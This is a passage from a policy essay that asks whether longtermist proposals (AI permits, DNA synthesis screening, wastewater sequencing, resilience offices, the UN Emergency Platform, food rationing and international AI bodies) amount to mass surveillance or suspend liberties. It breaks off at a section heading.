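| How long? | Indefinitely | Up to a year, longer with Congress | 19 days |
| Appeal? | Appeal board, then courts | None mentioned for the order itself | Very limited |
| Who holds the power? | A new agency, whose head the Senate confirms | The president; at first, the administrator alone | The Commerce Department |

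The permits would give the government a great deal of information about a few companies and little about anybody else, so they do not amount to mass surveillance. The chip registry is the exception, because a loose definition of the chips it covered could have brought in ordinary owners of powerful computers. If it covered only data-centre processors, it would resemble the registries that other organizations have proposed, apart from the criminal penalties for private sales. The 2025 version removed the danger to ordinary owners by limiting the reports to wholesalers.

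Whether the permits would suspend liberties depends partly on whether training or releasing a model is speech. Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz answered that Cato says such things about almost any regulation. But Duffield has some support from Mark and Scher (2025), even though Scher works at MIRI, which wants far stricter controls than the Center did. In *Governing AI R&D*, they conclude that classifying AI research as secret would be a classic prior restraint, and that restricting the open release of models would be an administrative one. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A ban on publishing research would therefore restrict speech in the ordinary sense, whereas a permit to run a very large data centre is much like a permit to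 run a chemical plant.

The emergency powers come closer to what the critics fear. Officials could stop people from working or publishing, seize their equipment and order them out of their own buildings, and the bill does not require a judge to approve this beforehand. The constitution would still normally require a warrant for a search, and most of the targets would be corporations. But as written, the 2024 text would let officials suspend the liberties of the few thousand people who build frontier models. The Center could have required a hearing within days without weakening the power to act fast.

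## Screening of synthetic DNA and early detection of outbreaks

Longtermist organizations want suppliers to check every order for custom-made DNA, and governments to search wastewater for new diseases. These pandemic proposals affect more people than proposals about frontier AI, because laboratories all over the world buy custom-made DNA and nearly everybody in a city contributes to its sewage.

### What happens to an order

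A researcher who needs a piece of DNA usually enters its sequence on a supplier's website, and the supplier makes the molecule and mails it. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus this way, from chemically synthesized pieces. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces today's screening practice to that experiment. Companies had screening software by the mid-2000s, about a decade before anybody used the word "longtermism".

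Suppliers of synthetic DNA screen both the ordered sequence and the customer. Software cuts the sequence into short overlapping stretches and compares each with a list of "sequences of concern", which help make a pathogen or toxin dangerous. The supplier checks whether the customer and the institution are real and have a plausible use for the order. If something looks wrong, a trained employee examines the match and may question the customer or call the institution's biosafety officer. The employee then ships the order, refuses it or reports it.

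Screening software checks only stretches of DNA that meet a minimum length, so a buyer could evade it by ordering a dangerous gene in shorter pieces. The 2024 American rules set the minimum at 200 nucleotides (DNA letters) until October 2026, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The new American policy sets it at 50. SecureDNA, a free system designed by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and a group of cryptographers, checks stretches as short as 30.

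Screening for short stretches of DNA could cause more false alarms, since harmless organisms share many of them with dangerous relatives. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 real orders from the United States, Europe and China, containing 67 million letters. It flagged 0.91 per cent of the genes and refused 0.41 per cent. The team reports no random false alarms, but it counts a refusal as correct if the gene came from a close relative of a listed pathogen, and a laboratory studying that relative might disagree. The team estimates that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would initially be refused.

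Cost is a minor obstacle to screening. Baum and colleagues ran their prototype on about $8,000 worth of servers a year, and they estimate that $50,000 of hardware could screen the world's orders for five years. Most suppliers would need one $2,000 computer. Human review costs more, and its relative cost rises with the volume of orders. Even so, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, voluntarily screen an estimated 80 per cent of global production.

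These figures are weak evidence of how often a dangerous order gets through. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz 2026) tested four programs on fragments of dangerous proteins that AI had rewritten. Two programs reliably caught fragments as short as 50 letters, and upgrades improved the other two. The designers of SecureDNA expect this kind of screening to fail eventually, when AI can design many working proteins unlike any on a list.

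### How SecureDNA hides the order and the list

A company's DNA order may contain a trade secret, and a complete list of hazards would help terrorists choose what to order. SecureDNA therefore has to check each order against the list without revealing the order to whoever holds the list, or the list to the supplier.

Comparing hashes, an obvious method, would let a snooper discover much of the list. A hash is a scrambled version of some data that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and identical inputs always give identical outputs. A stretch of 30 letters has only 4^30, or about 10^18, possible values, and the snooper could start by hashing the published genomes of known viruses and looking for matches.

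SecureDNA adds a secret key, *k*, which neither the supplier nor the database holds. In the standard form of the technique, the supplier converts a stretch of DNA into a number *h*, picks a random number *b*, and sends *h^b* to a separate keyserver. The keyserver raises this to the power *k* and returns *h^(bk)*. The supplier then removes *b* to get *h^k*. The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backwards to the exponents, so the keyserver cannot recover *h* and the supplier cannot recover *k*.

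The database holds a table of every hazardous stretch, transformed in the same way. The supplier sends *h^k*, which the database checks against the table. If there is no match, whoever runs the database can tell how long the order is and perhaps that some part of it also appeared in another order. The keyserver limits how many queries a supplier can make, so that nobody can reconstruct the list by guessing.

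A single keyserver would be a tempting target, so the designers split *k* into shares held by several servers. In their example, any three of five servers can answer a query together, but a thief who breaks into two learns nothing about the key. The servers also replace their shares regularly, so a thief would have to break into three between replacements.

An outside review, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), found weaknesses in how the computers identify one another. An impostor could evade the query limits, and a supplier might not notice if someone altered the database's response. Orders would stay secret even if the ordinary encryption of internet traffic failed, but the system's other protections would fail with it.

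The supplier must read the sequence to make it, so the mathematics does not hide anything from the supplier. If the law requires suppliers to keep those sequences, their files become the main threat to privacy.

### Who asks for screening, and who pays them

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a Washington organization that first worked on nuclear threats and later took up biological ones. It set up the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organization that offers DNA suppliers a free screening tool. SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded, works on both screening and outbreak detection.

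Longtermist funders support all of these bodies to some degree. Baum and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, Effective Giving and an anonymous Chinese philanthropist for supporting their research, and say they took no government money to keep the system internationally neutral. Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million in 2017 and has supported NTI's biosecurity work. SecureBio clearly counts as a longtermist organization. NTI and the Johns Hopkins center have other sources of income, so only the programmes that longtermist funders pay for should count as longtermist.

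Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds this field, has stated its aims more precisely than most. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), it calls for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 per cent to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate buyers to face little cost or delay. Another aim is "strategic ambiguity", which means publishing too little for a criminal to work out which suppliers are lax. That is sensible security, but outsiders would also find it harder to check how suppliers treat their customers.

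Support for screening extends well beyond these groups. The Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation organized an open letter in June 2026, reproduced in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Its supporters included heads of AI companies, AI sceptics, biologists and former White House officials. They asked Congress to make screening compulsory and wanted suppliers to record orders and sequence data, including sequences that look harmless on their own, so that investigators could trace an attack.

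### The law so far

The White House issued its first binding framework for screening synthetic DNA on 29 April 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the framework made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding. Grant holders could therefore buy only from suppliers that complied, and those suppliers vouched for their own compliance.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days (Executive Order 14292). They missed the deadline by 15 months. Legis1 (2026) reports that as late as July 2026 the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether they had finished.

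The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test screening systems instead of letting suppliers certify themselves. Suppliers must verify customers and keep records for at least eight years, and approved screeners must report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

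The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, new synthesizers may run only jobs that an approved screener has authorized. Bostrom suggested leaving synthesis to a few monitored companies, but the new rule lets laboratories keep their own machines, subject to this outside screening.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would close that gap by covering every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January. The Commerce Department would write the list of dangerous sequences, audit suppliers and test them with fake orders. The attorney general could ask a court to fine individuals up to $500,000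 and companies up to $750,000 for violating the screening rules.

PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) shows that a related House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 31 August. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless members pass them first. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two and aims for a law early in the next Congress.

Britain published screening guidance in October 2024, but compliance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory across the EU; the Parliament and the member states seem not to have adopted it yet. American rules may have a wider effect than either. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects foreign suppliers to adopt them to keep selling to American customers.

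### Objections from laboratories

Some of the best-informed critics say the new policy does too little. In 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), which draws on reporting by the journal Science, Esvelt welcomes the policy but worries that buyers could still order short pieces from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rule doesn't cover machines already in use, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. She would put more money into vaccines and hospitals. Esvelt also expects much more work for biosafety officers, and the government has not guaranteed NIST the money for its part.

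Small suppliers have reason to fear that large ones will shape the rules to suit themselves. Hovde, Weathers and Franz reply in *Competitive Compliance* (2026) that uniform standards would stop careless firms from undercutting responsible ones. They cite a British estimate that every £1 spent on screening brings £3.50 in security benefits. That figure depends heavily on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows, but the software is cheap enough that the benefits plausibly exceed the cost.

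Community laboratories, where amateurs and independent scientists share equipment, often lack a biosafety officer, and many suppliers won't ship to a home address. The Senate bill would let suppliers offer faster review to accredited universities and other institutions with a good record, which could leave independent researchers waiting longer. It would also exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. SecureDNA lets an approved laboratory attach a digital permit to its orders, and Baum and colleagues say that independent researchers could buy biosafety approval as a commercial service. That would help researchers who can afford the service, but neither arrangement gives a rejected customer a right of appeal.

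The privacy objection is strongest against record-keeping. Eight years of orders would show what a laboratory was working on, including research that its competitors or a hostile official would like to know about. Baum and colleagues suggest a better design, which would keep only hashes of past orders and divide the keys among trusted parties, who would release them after a catastrophe. Investigators could then search old orders for a newly discovered hazard without opening everything else. The open letter asks for records of the sequences themselves and does not mention this option.

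Orders split among suppliers pose much the same problem as split AI training runs, because suppliers can detect them only by pooling information. The Senate bill limits the shared information to potential sequences of concern and requires a "privacy-preserving" method. It shields customers' details from public-records requests but doesn't prohibit other government agencies from using them.

### Searching sewage for new diseases

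Most wastewater monitoring tests for particular germs, such as poliovirus or the virus that causes COVID-19, so it cannot detect an unknown virus. Metagenomic sequencing can, because it reads fragments of whatever genetic material a sample contains.

Technicians collect sewage from a treatment plant or an aircraft's tank, concentrate the viruses, extract the genetic material and sequence a huge number of fragments. Software sorts the fragments by organism. Analysts can then look for signs of engineering in a known virus, or for an unfamiliar sequence that quickly becomes more common from week to week. SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory does this kind of work.

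The method requires a lot of sequencing because a new virus would be rare in a sample. If one fragment in 100 million comes from the virus, and analysts want 100 such fragments before they trust the signal, they must read 10 billion fragments. If 0.1 per cent of these are human, the laboratory will have read 10 million pieces of people's DNA.

If a laboratory read 10 million pieces of human DNA from a sewage plant that serves 500,000 people, it would have an average of 20 pieces per person. At 150 letters each, that is about 3,000 letters per resident, or a millionth of a genome, with no label showing which pieces belong together. Identifying a stranger from such a mixture looks close to impossible.

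Smaller groups have less privacy. The same amount of human material from an aircraft with 200 passengers would contain about 7.5 million letters of DNA per person, including thousands of places where people commonly differ. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that anyone with a person's genetic profile can detect that person's DNA in a mixture, even when it makes up less than 1 per cent of the total. They used richer data than sewage would provide, but police forces and genealogy companies hold millions of profiles, so the risk is more than theoretical. An airline already knows who was on board, so the new information would be about the passengers' genes and health.

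The usual safeguard is to compare every fragment with the human genome and delete the matches before storing or sharing the data. Free software does this well, though the laboratory still reads the human fragments first. Sampling only at large treatment plants protects people's privacy more reliably, but it loses the early warning that sampling at airports can provide.

Wastewater monitoring also raises civil-liberties concerns. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that police need no warrant to search rubbish left at the kerb, and legal scholars, including Natalie Ram and Lance Gable, have asked whether sewage has any more protection. Police in the Chinese city of Zhongshan have used sewage tests in drug investigations. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies urged a firewall between wastewater data and law enforcement.

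In its response to an open letter about the pace of AI research, the Institute for Progress asked for $80 million a year to add metagenomic sequencing to existing checks on travellers, wastewater and patients. The request, reproduced on oliviahelens, a blog by one of the institute's biosecurity staff, mentions no limit on the use of human genetic fragments and no minimum number of people per sample. It is only a few sentences long, so these omissions matter less than they would in a bill.

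### Limits on information about pathogens

The institute also wants the government to test "tiered access" to a narrow set of pathogen data, in which people would need some kind of approval to see the most dangerous part. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, also treats governing biological data as part of prevention.

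Scientists have good reason to be wary of such limits. Vaccine developers began work on COVID-19 within days of the release of the virus's genome in January 2020, without asking permission. Any restriction would need a quick exception for outbreaks and a way to challenge refusals, and the institute's short proposal doesn't spell out either. Still, requiring credentials from some users of a database is much less restrictive than banning publication.

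SecureDNA's designers go further, suggesting that protein-design software be available only through online services that log hazardous designs so that screening systems can recognize them later. To identify these designs, a service would have to examine its users' work. That would move monitoring from the purchase of a molecule to an earlier stage of research, when a scientist may only be exploring an idea. The suggestion appears in the discussion section of a technical paper, and no bill described here contains it.

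### Masks, clean air and lockdowns

The Institute for Progress asks for stockpiles of respirators, factories ready to make vaccines and drugs at short notice, and advance orders for antivirals that work against many viruses. It also asks for large trials of two ways to clean indoor air: far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs and seems to do little harm to people, and glycol vapours. It wants incentives for building owners to install such equipment. Its list doesn't include lockdowns, which some critics associate with pandemic planning, or compulsory vaccination or vaccine passports.

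Esvelt's 2022 plan *Delay, Detect, Defend* similarly calls for good enough protective equipment for the workers who keep food, water, power and policing going through a very deadly pandemic. A society with enough respirators and clean air would have less need to order people to stay at home. But there is not yet enough of this equipment, and if such a pandemic struck before there was, people outside these jobs would probably have to stay at home.

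The Johns Hopkins center has a longer and more mixed record. In 2006, when its predecessor was at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and Open Philanthropy was still years from existing, Thomas Inglesby and three colleagues argued that governments should not seriously consider large-scale quarantine for influenza. In April 2020 the center advised governors on how to lift COVID-19 restrictions in stages. It took the existing stay-at-home orders as its starting point and did not call for their immediate repeal. This record is inconsistent with both a plan for permanent emergency rule and a principled refusal of all compulsion.

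Detection can also lead to compulsion when the sample comes from a small group. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found traces of the COVID-19 virus in one dormitory's sewage, tested all 311 people who lived or worked there, and found two infected students. The university probably prevented an outbreak, but it also moved within days from an anonymous sample to tests on named people.

### Screening and detection compared

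| Question | US screening policy of November 2026 | Senate screening bill | Proposed wastewater sequencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people? | Federally funded buyers of synthetic DNA | All customers of suppliers in the US market | Everyone whose sewage reaches a sampling site |
| What data, and any content? | Identity and order records, for at least eight years | Identity; suppliers pool data on suspect orders | Mixed genetic fragments, some of them human |
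| Suspicion required? | No | No | No |
| Independent approval first? | No | No | None mentioned |
| Penalties? | Loss of federal funding for up to five years | Up to $750,000, through a court | None |
| How long? | Indefinitely, with a review at least every four years | Indefinitely, with a review at least every two years | Indefinitely, if funding continues |
| Appeal? | None mentioned for a refused order | Courts for accused violators; none mentioned for refused customers | None mentioned |
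| Who holds the power? | NIST and funding agencies; the FBI receives reports | The Commerce Department | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |

Like mass surveillance, screening checks people whom nobody suspects. But it covers only the buyers of a specialized product, most of whom order on behalf of a laboratory. Pharmacists keep comparable records of prescriptions for dangerous drugs. Screening also doesn't suspend liberties in the sense used here, since a refused customer loses only an order. The retained records and direct reports to the FBI are the parts most open to abuse. Monrad and colleagues plan to develop ways of reporting signs of misuse to the police, and they want to extend safeguards to contract laboratories and to materials such as live pathogens.

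Wastewater sequencing covers far more people but normally reveals much less about each of them. It meets the literal definition of mass surveillance, as a census does, but the label is misleading for a large treatment plant, because the data describe a whole city and nobody can realistically link them to a resident. The label becomes more accurate when the sample comes from a smaller group, such as the people on an aircraft or in a dormitory, or when a laboratory keeps human sequences. A law could address most of these privacy concerns by setting a minimum number of people per sample, with a narrow exception for airports, requiring laboratories to delete human sequences, and denying police access to the data.

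## Resilience planning and institutions for future generations

Longtermist organizations also ask governments to prepare for disasters that prevention fails to stop, and to give future people some voice in decisions made now. Most of these requests put duties on officials rather than citizens. The harder cases concern what governments or the United Nations could do once an emergency begins.

### Risk offices in London and Washington

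The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, says it draws on some ideas from effective altruism, and it counts as a longtermist organization by both aim and funding. It made its main proposals in June 2021 in *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), which called on the British government to manage extreme risks the way banks manage financial ones, with "three lines of defence". Departments would manage their own risks, a central office under a chief risk officer would check their work, and an institute outside government would scrutinize both. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Extreme Risks Working Paper 2021-1* (2021) justified the scheme by citing Britain's poor planning for COVID-19.

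In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, submitted to Parliament, Toby Ord proposed a research unit on AI and biological risks, a unit in the Cabinet Office or Treasury, and another in the Foreign Office. He also suggested amending the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public spending. At the discount rates then in force (3.5 per cent a year for 30 years, 3 per cent for the next 45, then 2.5 per cent), a benefit worth £1 million in a century counted for about £51,000 today. Changing those rates would affect many budgets without giving officials power over anyone.

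*Future Proof* included one request that would bind private parties: compulsory screening of DNA orders, which remains voluntary in Britain. The rest of the programme partly succeeded. In the summer of 2022 the Institute for Government complained that a resilience strategy promised for the spring had not appeared. The government published a Resilience Framework that December, with a new head of resilience and an annual statement to Parliament, but without the independent institute.

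U.S. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* in June of that year. It would have created a committee drawn from several agencies. Congress passed a version in December as part of the annual defence bill, and the U.S. Code now gives the committee's job to the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency. They must report to Congress within a year and then every ten years, with a forecast of whether the risks will grow over the next decade and any recommendations for new laws.

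The Act also requires a plan for meeting the population's basic needs after a catastrophe, and an exercise to test it. According to U.S. *Senate Report 117-254*, the bill's strategy was meant to promote local readiness and "non-reliance on government relief", which fits poorly with a desire to make citizens depend on the state. The Act itself authorizes no money, creates no offence, and imposes no duties on private persons.

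RAND researchers published the first assessment for the department in October 2024, ten months late. They covered nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, AI, supervolcanoes and asteroids, and concluded that the overall risk had been rising. Global Shield, an advocacy group that started work in 2024 and aims to reduce global catastrophic risk, has made carrying out the Act its priority in the United States. The group favours "all-hazards" plans, which would help in many kinds of disaster. If anything, the Act requires too little, because an assessment of AI from 2024 is already badly out of date and another is not due for most of a decade.

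### Who speaks for people not yet born

Several countries created offices for future generations before longtermism had any political presence. The best known is in Wales, where a 2015 act requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The act also funds a commissioner, at roughly £1.5 million a year, to advise and review those bodies. They must take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have good reason not to, but the commissioner cannot overrule a minister or fine a company.

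Stronger offices have not lasted. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner in 2001 who could delay a bill by asking for time to study it. Parliament did not fill the post again after his term ended in 2006. Hungary's commissioner, who began work in 2008, could investigate environmental damage by private companies as well as by the state. When a new constitution took effect in 2012, the post became a deputy's job in the general ombudsman's office.

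Longtermists have tried to copy the Welsh model. Cambridge students worried about existential risk helped to set up a parliamentary group for future generations in London in 2017, and it supported a bill by Lord Bird, the founder of The Big Issue, for a British commissioner. The bill never became law. *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a 2020 paper by Tyler John and William MacAskill, went much further and suggested an upper house of parliament for future generations, with members chosen by lot. A proposal by philosophers carries less weight than a bill, but this one raises a fair democratic objection. Future people cannot vote out a representative who misjudges their interests. Unlike an adviser who can only publish reports, a chamber that could block elected politicians in their name would have real power and answer to nobody.

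UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the cause of future generations in a 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*. UN News' *Guterres bids to ‘breathe new life’ into our global future* (2023) reports that he later asked for an envoy for future generations, a declaration of duties to the future, and a commission where countries could compare their efforts. Member states adopted the declaration in September 2024, but it created no commission. In March 2025 Guterres was still promising to appoint the envoy later that year.

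The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank founded in 2021, worked hard on this agenda. Its *SI OCA Plan* (2022) found that 15 of Guterres's 69 proposals bore on long-term governance. The institute chose seven to work on, including the envoy, the declaration and a regular report on global risks. It planned briefings, retreats and dinners with officials, and hoped for new institutions that would support future generations "over decades". A critic could fairly call that an attempt by a small group to shape lasting institutions, but the institute sought only the power for those institutions to advise and be heard.

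### The Emergency Platform

In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres also proposed an "Emergency Platform" for crises such as a pandemic, a huge cyberattack or a breakdown in world trade. This proposal looks much more like what critics fear. The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) explains how the platform would work. The General Assembly would give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene it. He would consult the Assembly's president, relevant governments and various agencies, but would make the decision himself. He would then choose who took part, from governments and banks to companies and charities. Participants would make commitments, which might be money or "a significant policy shift", and accept accountability for them. The platform would run for a limited period, which the Secretary-General could extend for as long as necessary.

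The Federalist's *The U.N. Is Planning To Seize Global ‘Emergency’ Powers With Biden’s Support* (2023) called this possibly the biggest power grab in the U.N.'s history and warned that the United States "could cease to exist". The article is right that the Secretary-General could have renewed a platform indefinitely without asking member states. But it omits the requirement that every platform fully respect states' sovereignty and political independence. It also assumes that holding someone accountable for a promise means having authority over them.

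The German economics writer Norbert Häring made a better argument in *UN Secretary-General is asking for authority to call a global emergency* (2024). He conceded that the platform could formally only make recommendations, but expected poor countries to find them hard to refuse if the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund took part. The proposal partly supports him, because it asks international financial institutions to cooperate with the Secretary-General and report to him during a crisis, though it leaves them answerable to their own governing bodies. Häring also pointed out that the list of triggers begins with large climatic or environmental events, so a Secretary-General might have declared an emergency on the day he got the power.

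In an article for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Peter Hoffman and Richard Ponzio replied to similar criticism from the Heritage Foundation. They wrote that participation would be voluntary and no decision legally binding, though they accepted that the rules for closing a platform needed more work. They are right about the law, because the UN Charter doesn't let the General Assembly order a state to impose a lockdown or seize property. The Assembly therefore could not have given Guterres that power. He had already convened a very similar group on his own initiative for the food and energy crisis of 2022, and the Assembly welcomed it afterwards.

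Governments weakened the text on emergency platforms in stages. Hoffman (2024), in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, traces the changes through drafts of the Pact for the Future, the agreement that world leaders were to adopt in September 2024. Under the May draft, the Secretary-General was to "convene and operationalize" platforms. By July, he was to develop protocols in consultation with member states, with criteria for starting and ending each platform. Some of the strongest resistance came from developing countries and China, which feared interference in their affairs or thought that only crises affecting rich countries would qualify. Under a third revision, which Häring quotes, the Secretary-General was only to present protocols for states to consider.

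The final text does not mention emergency platforms. Action 54 of the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024) asks the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" to a stronger response, "within existing authorities" and in consultation with member states. Häring, who had warned about the plan, reported in *Emergency powers for the UN Secretary-General are quietly dropped* (2024) that it had been dropped only days before the summit. The UN General Assembly adopted the Pact without a vote on 22 September. The United Nations' page on Action 54(a) describes the follow-up as an internal task team, a short paper, and consultations planned for the end of 2025.

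The platform is weak evidence about what longtermists want. The Simon Institute left it out of its seven priorities, although it may have been among the other eight proposals that the institute considered relevant. Guterres had the pandemic and the unequal distribution of vaccines in mind, and he could want better coordination without any theory about the far future. Still, the institute told others who care about future generations to support the wider process, and anyone who promotes a package of reforms should also examine the powers that it would create in the parts they did not choose.

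### Kemp's "stomp reflex"

Luke Kemp would expect an emergency power to do harm even if the people who created it meant well. In April 2021, several months before *Democratising Risk*, he wrote for the BBC about politicians' habit of reaching for power in a crisis, as his Cambridge institute notes in *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021). In a radio interview that August, he discussed the laws and surveillance that governments had introduced against COVID-19 and the concern that exceptional rules may become the norm.

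His historical examples include the Patriot Act and the secrecy around nuclear weapons, but the most systematic evidence is Bjørnskov and Voigt's study *Emergencies* (2022), which links stronger constitutional emergency powers to more deaths in natural disasters. They call that result unexpected and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

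A comparison between countries cannot establish causation, because places with fragile institutions may both write stronger emergency powers into their constitutions and cope badly with earthquakes. But the finding casts doubt on the usual defence of planning ahead, which is that a government with a plan has less need to improvise coercion in a panic. Jason Green-Lowe defended emergency powers over AI partly on those grounds. The powers that Bjørnskov and Voigt studied were already in the constitution, not improvised. If the finding holds, writing powers down early does not make them safe, and a low bar for using them makes outcomes worse. Guterres's original proposal set a low bar, because one official would decide when to start and whether to continue.

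Preparing supplies is different, because a government with enough masks or grain has fewer reasons to order people about. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, for example, Taiwan built up its capacity to handle epidemics, which let it get through 2020 without a general lockdown. In February of that year it began rationing masks through national health insurance cards, so that everyone could buy a few each week. But its preparations also made it easier to monitor some people. It tracked the phones of those in quarantine and gave doctors access to patients' travel records.

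### Feeding people without sunlight

Food is a harder test of the reply to Kemp. A large nuclear war or volcanic eruption could put enough soot or sulphur into the upper atmosphere to dim sunlight for years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could cut the calories from the world's crops by about 90 per cent within a few years and kill more than five billion people. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which the engineer David Denkenberger co-founded in 2017, studies ways to prevent such a famine, including seaweed, sugar made from wood, protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, cheap greenhouses, and moving cold-tolerant crops to places where they would still grow. It asks governments for research money, pilot factories and national response plans, none of which compels anybody to do anything.

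In a milder disaster, the first step would be to stop using crops for animal feed and fuel. According to a 2013 study by Emily Cassidy and colleagues, people eat about 55 per cent of the world's crop calories directly and get another 4 per cent back as meat, milk and eggs. The rest goes to fuel and other industrial uses or is lost in raising animals. A harvest 40 per cent below normal would therefore still contain as many calories as people now eat, if nearly all of it went to them. A government could buy the grain from farmers. If it could not afford to, it would have to order them to sell it or to slaughter their herds, which would severely restrict private individuals.

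The next difficulty is distribution. Suppose a country has 70 per cent of the food it needs, and each person needs 2,100 kilocalories a day. Equal shares would give everybody 1,470. If the richer half kept buying a full 2,100, the poorer half would have 840, and most of them would eventually starve. Rationing is probably more humane, but the state would have to know who lives where, stop people from claiming twice, and punish illegal trading.

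Britain did all this in the Second World War. Officials began planning food control in 1936 and had printed ration books before the war broke out. In September 1939 the government registered the whole population and issued identity cards, partly to distribute the ration books. Rationing began in January 1940 and ended in 1954. Identity cards lasted until 1952, and by then the police were asking to see them for reasons unrelated to food or the war.

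The reply to Kemp is therefore strong for ALLFED's foods and weaker for allocation plans. Each extra tonne of food reduces the rationing needed. A rationing plan makes compulsion fairer and better organized but still requires it, so a response plan should limit the powers it grants. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, for example, lets ministers requisition property and restrict movement in an emergency, but their regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. To keep the powers longer, ministers must make new regulations.

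| Question | US Act of 2022 | Emergency Platform as proposed in 2023 | Food rationing, as in wartime Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people? | Federal officials | Governments and organizations that take part | Everybody |
| What data, and any content? | Assessments of risks | Data about the crisis | Names, addresses and entitlements |
| Suspicion required? | Does not arise | Does not arise | No |
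| Independent approval first? | Does not arise | No; the Secretary-General consults, then decides | No, though Parliament passed the enabling laws |
| Penalties? | None | None stated | Fines and prison for illegal trading |
| How long? | A report every ten years | A limited period, which the Secretary-General may extend | 14 years |
| Appeal? | Does not arise | None stated, but states may decline to take part | Courts for people accused of offences |
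| Who holds the power? | Homeland Security and FEMA | The Secretary-General | A food ministry |

Only rationing comes close to meeting the standard for mass surveillance, because it requires a file on every resident, although the file need not record much more than an address and an entitlement. Rationing would become a suspension of liberties if the controls continued after the shortage ended. The Emergency Platform gave nobody power to search, detain or silence a person, so even its strongest form would not count as mass surveillance or a suspension of liberties. However, a firm end date and a vote by member states on any extension would have addressed the critics' most reasonable complaint.

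## International agreements, from shared standards to a ban on superintelligence

Governments refused to give the UN Secretary-General a standing emergency power, partly because some of them feared interference in their affairs. They are similarly reluctant to accept international proposals about AI, but supporters have a strong reason to persist, because a dangerous system that one country declines to build may be built in another. The proposals range from committees that write reports to an agreement under which American and Chinese inspectors would approve other people's experiments. Thiel's fear of a world government that promises safety is easiest to understand as a response to proposals like the inspection agreement.

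### Panels, summits and an inspectorate

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. The summit led to further summits in other countries and to an international scientific report on AI safety, written under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel. The Future of Life Institute sent recommendations to the Bletchley meeting, but governments run and fund these efforts. A scientific panel can embarrass a government or a company by publishing what it finds, but it doesn't resemble what critics of longtermism fear, because it can't enter a building or forbid an experiment.

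An inspectorate would have more power. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries have declared their nuclear material and are not diverting it to weapons. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence would eventually need a similar agency. Guterres welcomed the idea the next month, but nobody has set up such an agency. The IAEA's inspectors cannot arrest anybody or close a reactor, though its board can refer a country to the UN Security Council. An AI agency with only those powers would mostly watch governments and a few large companies.

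### Two public appeals

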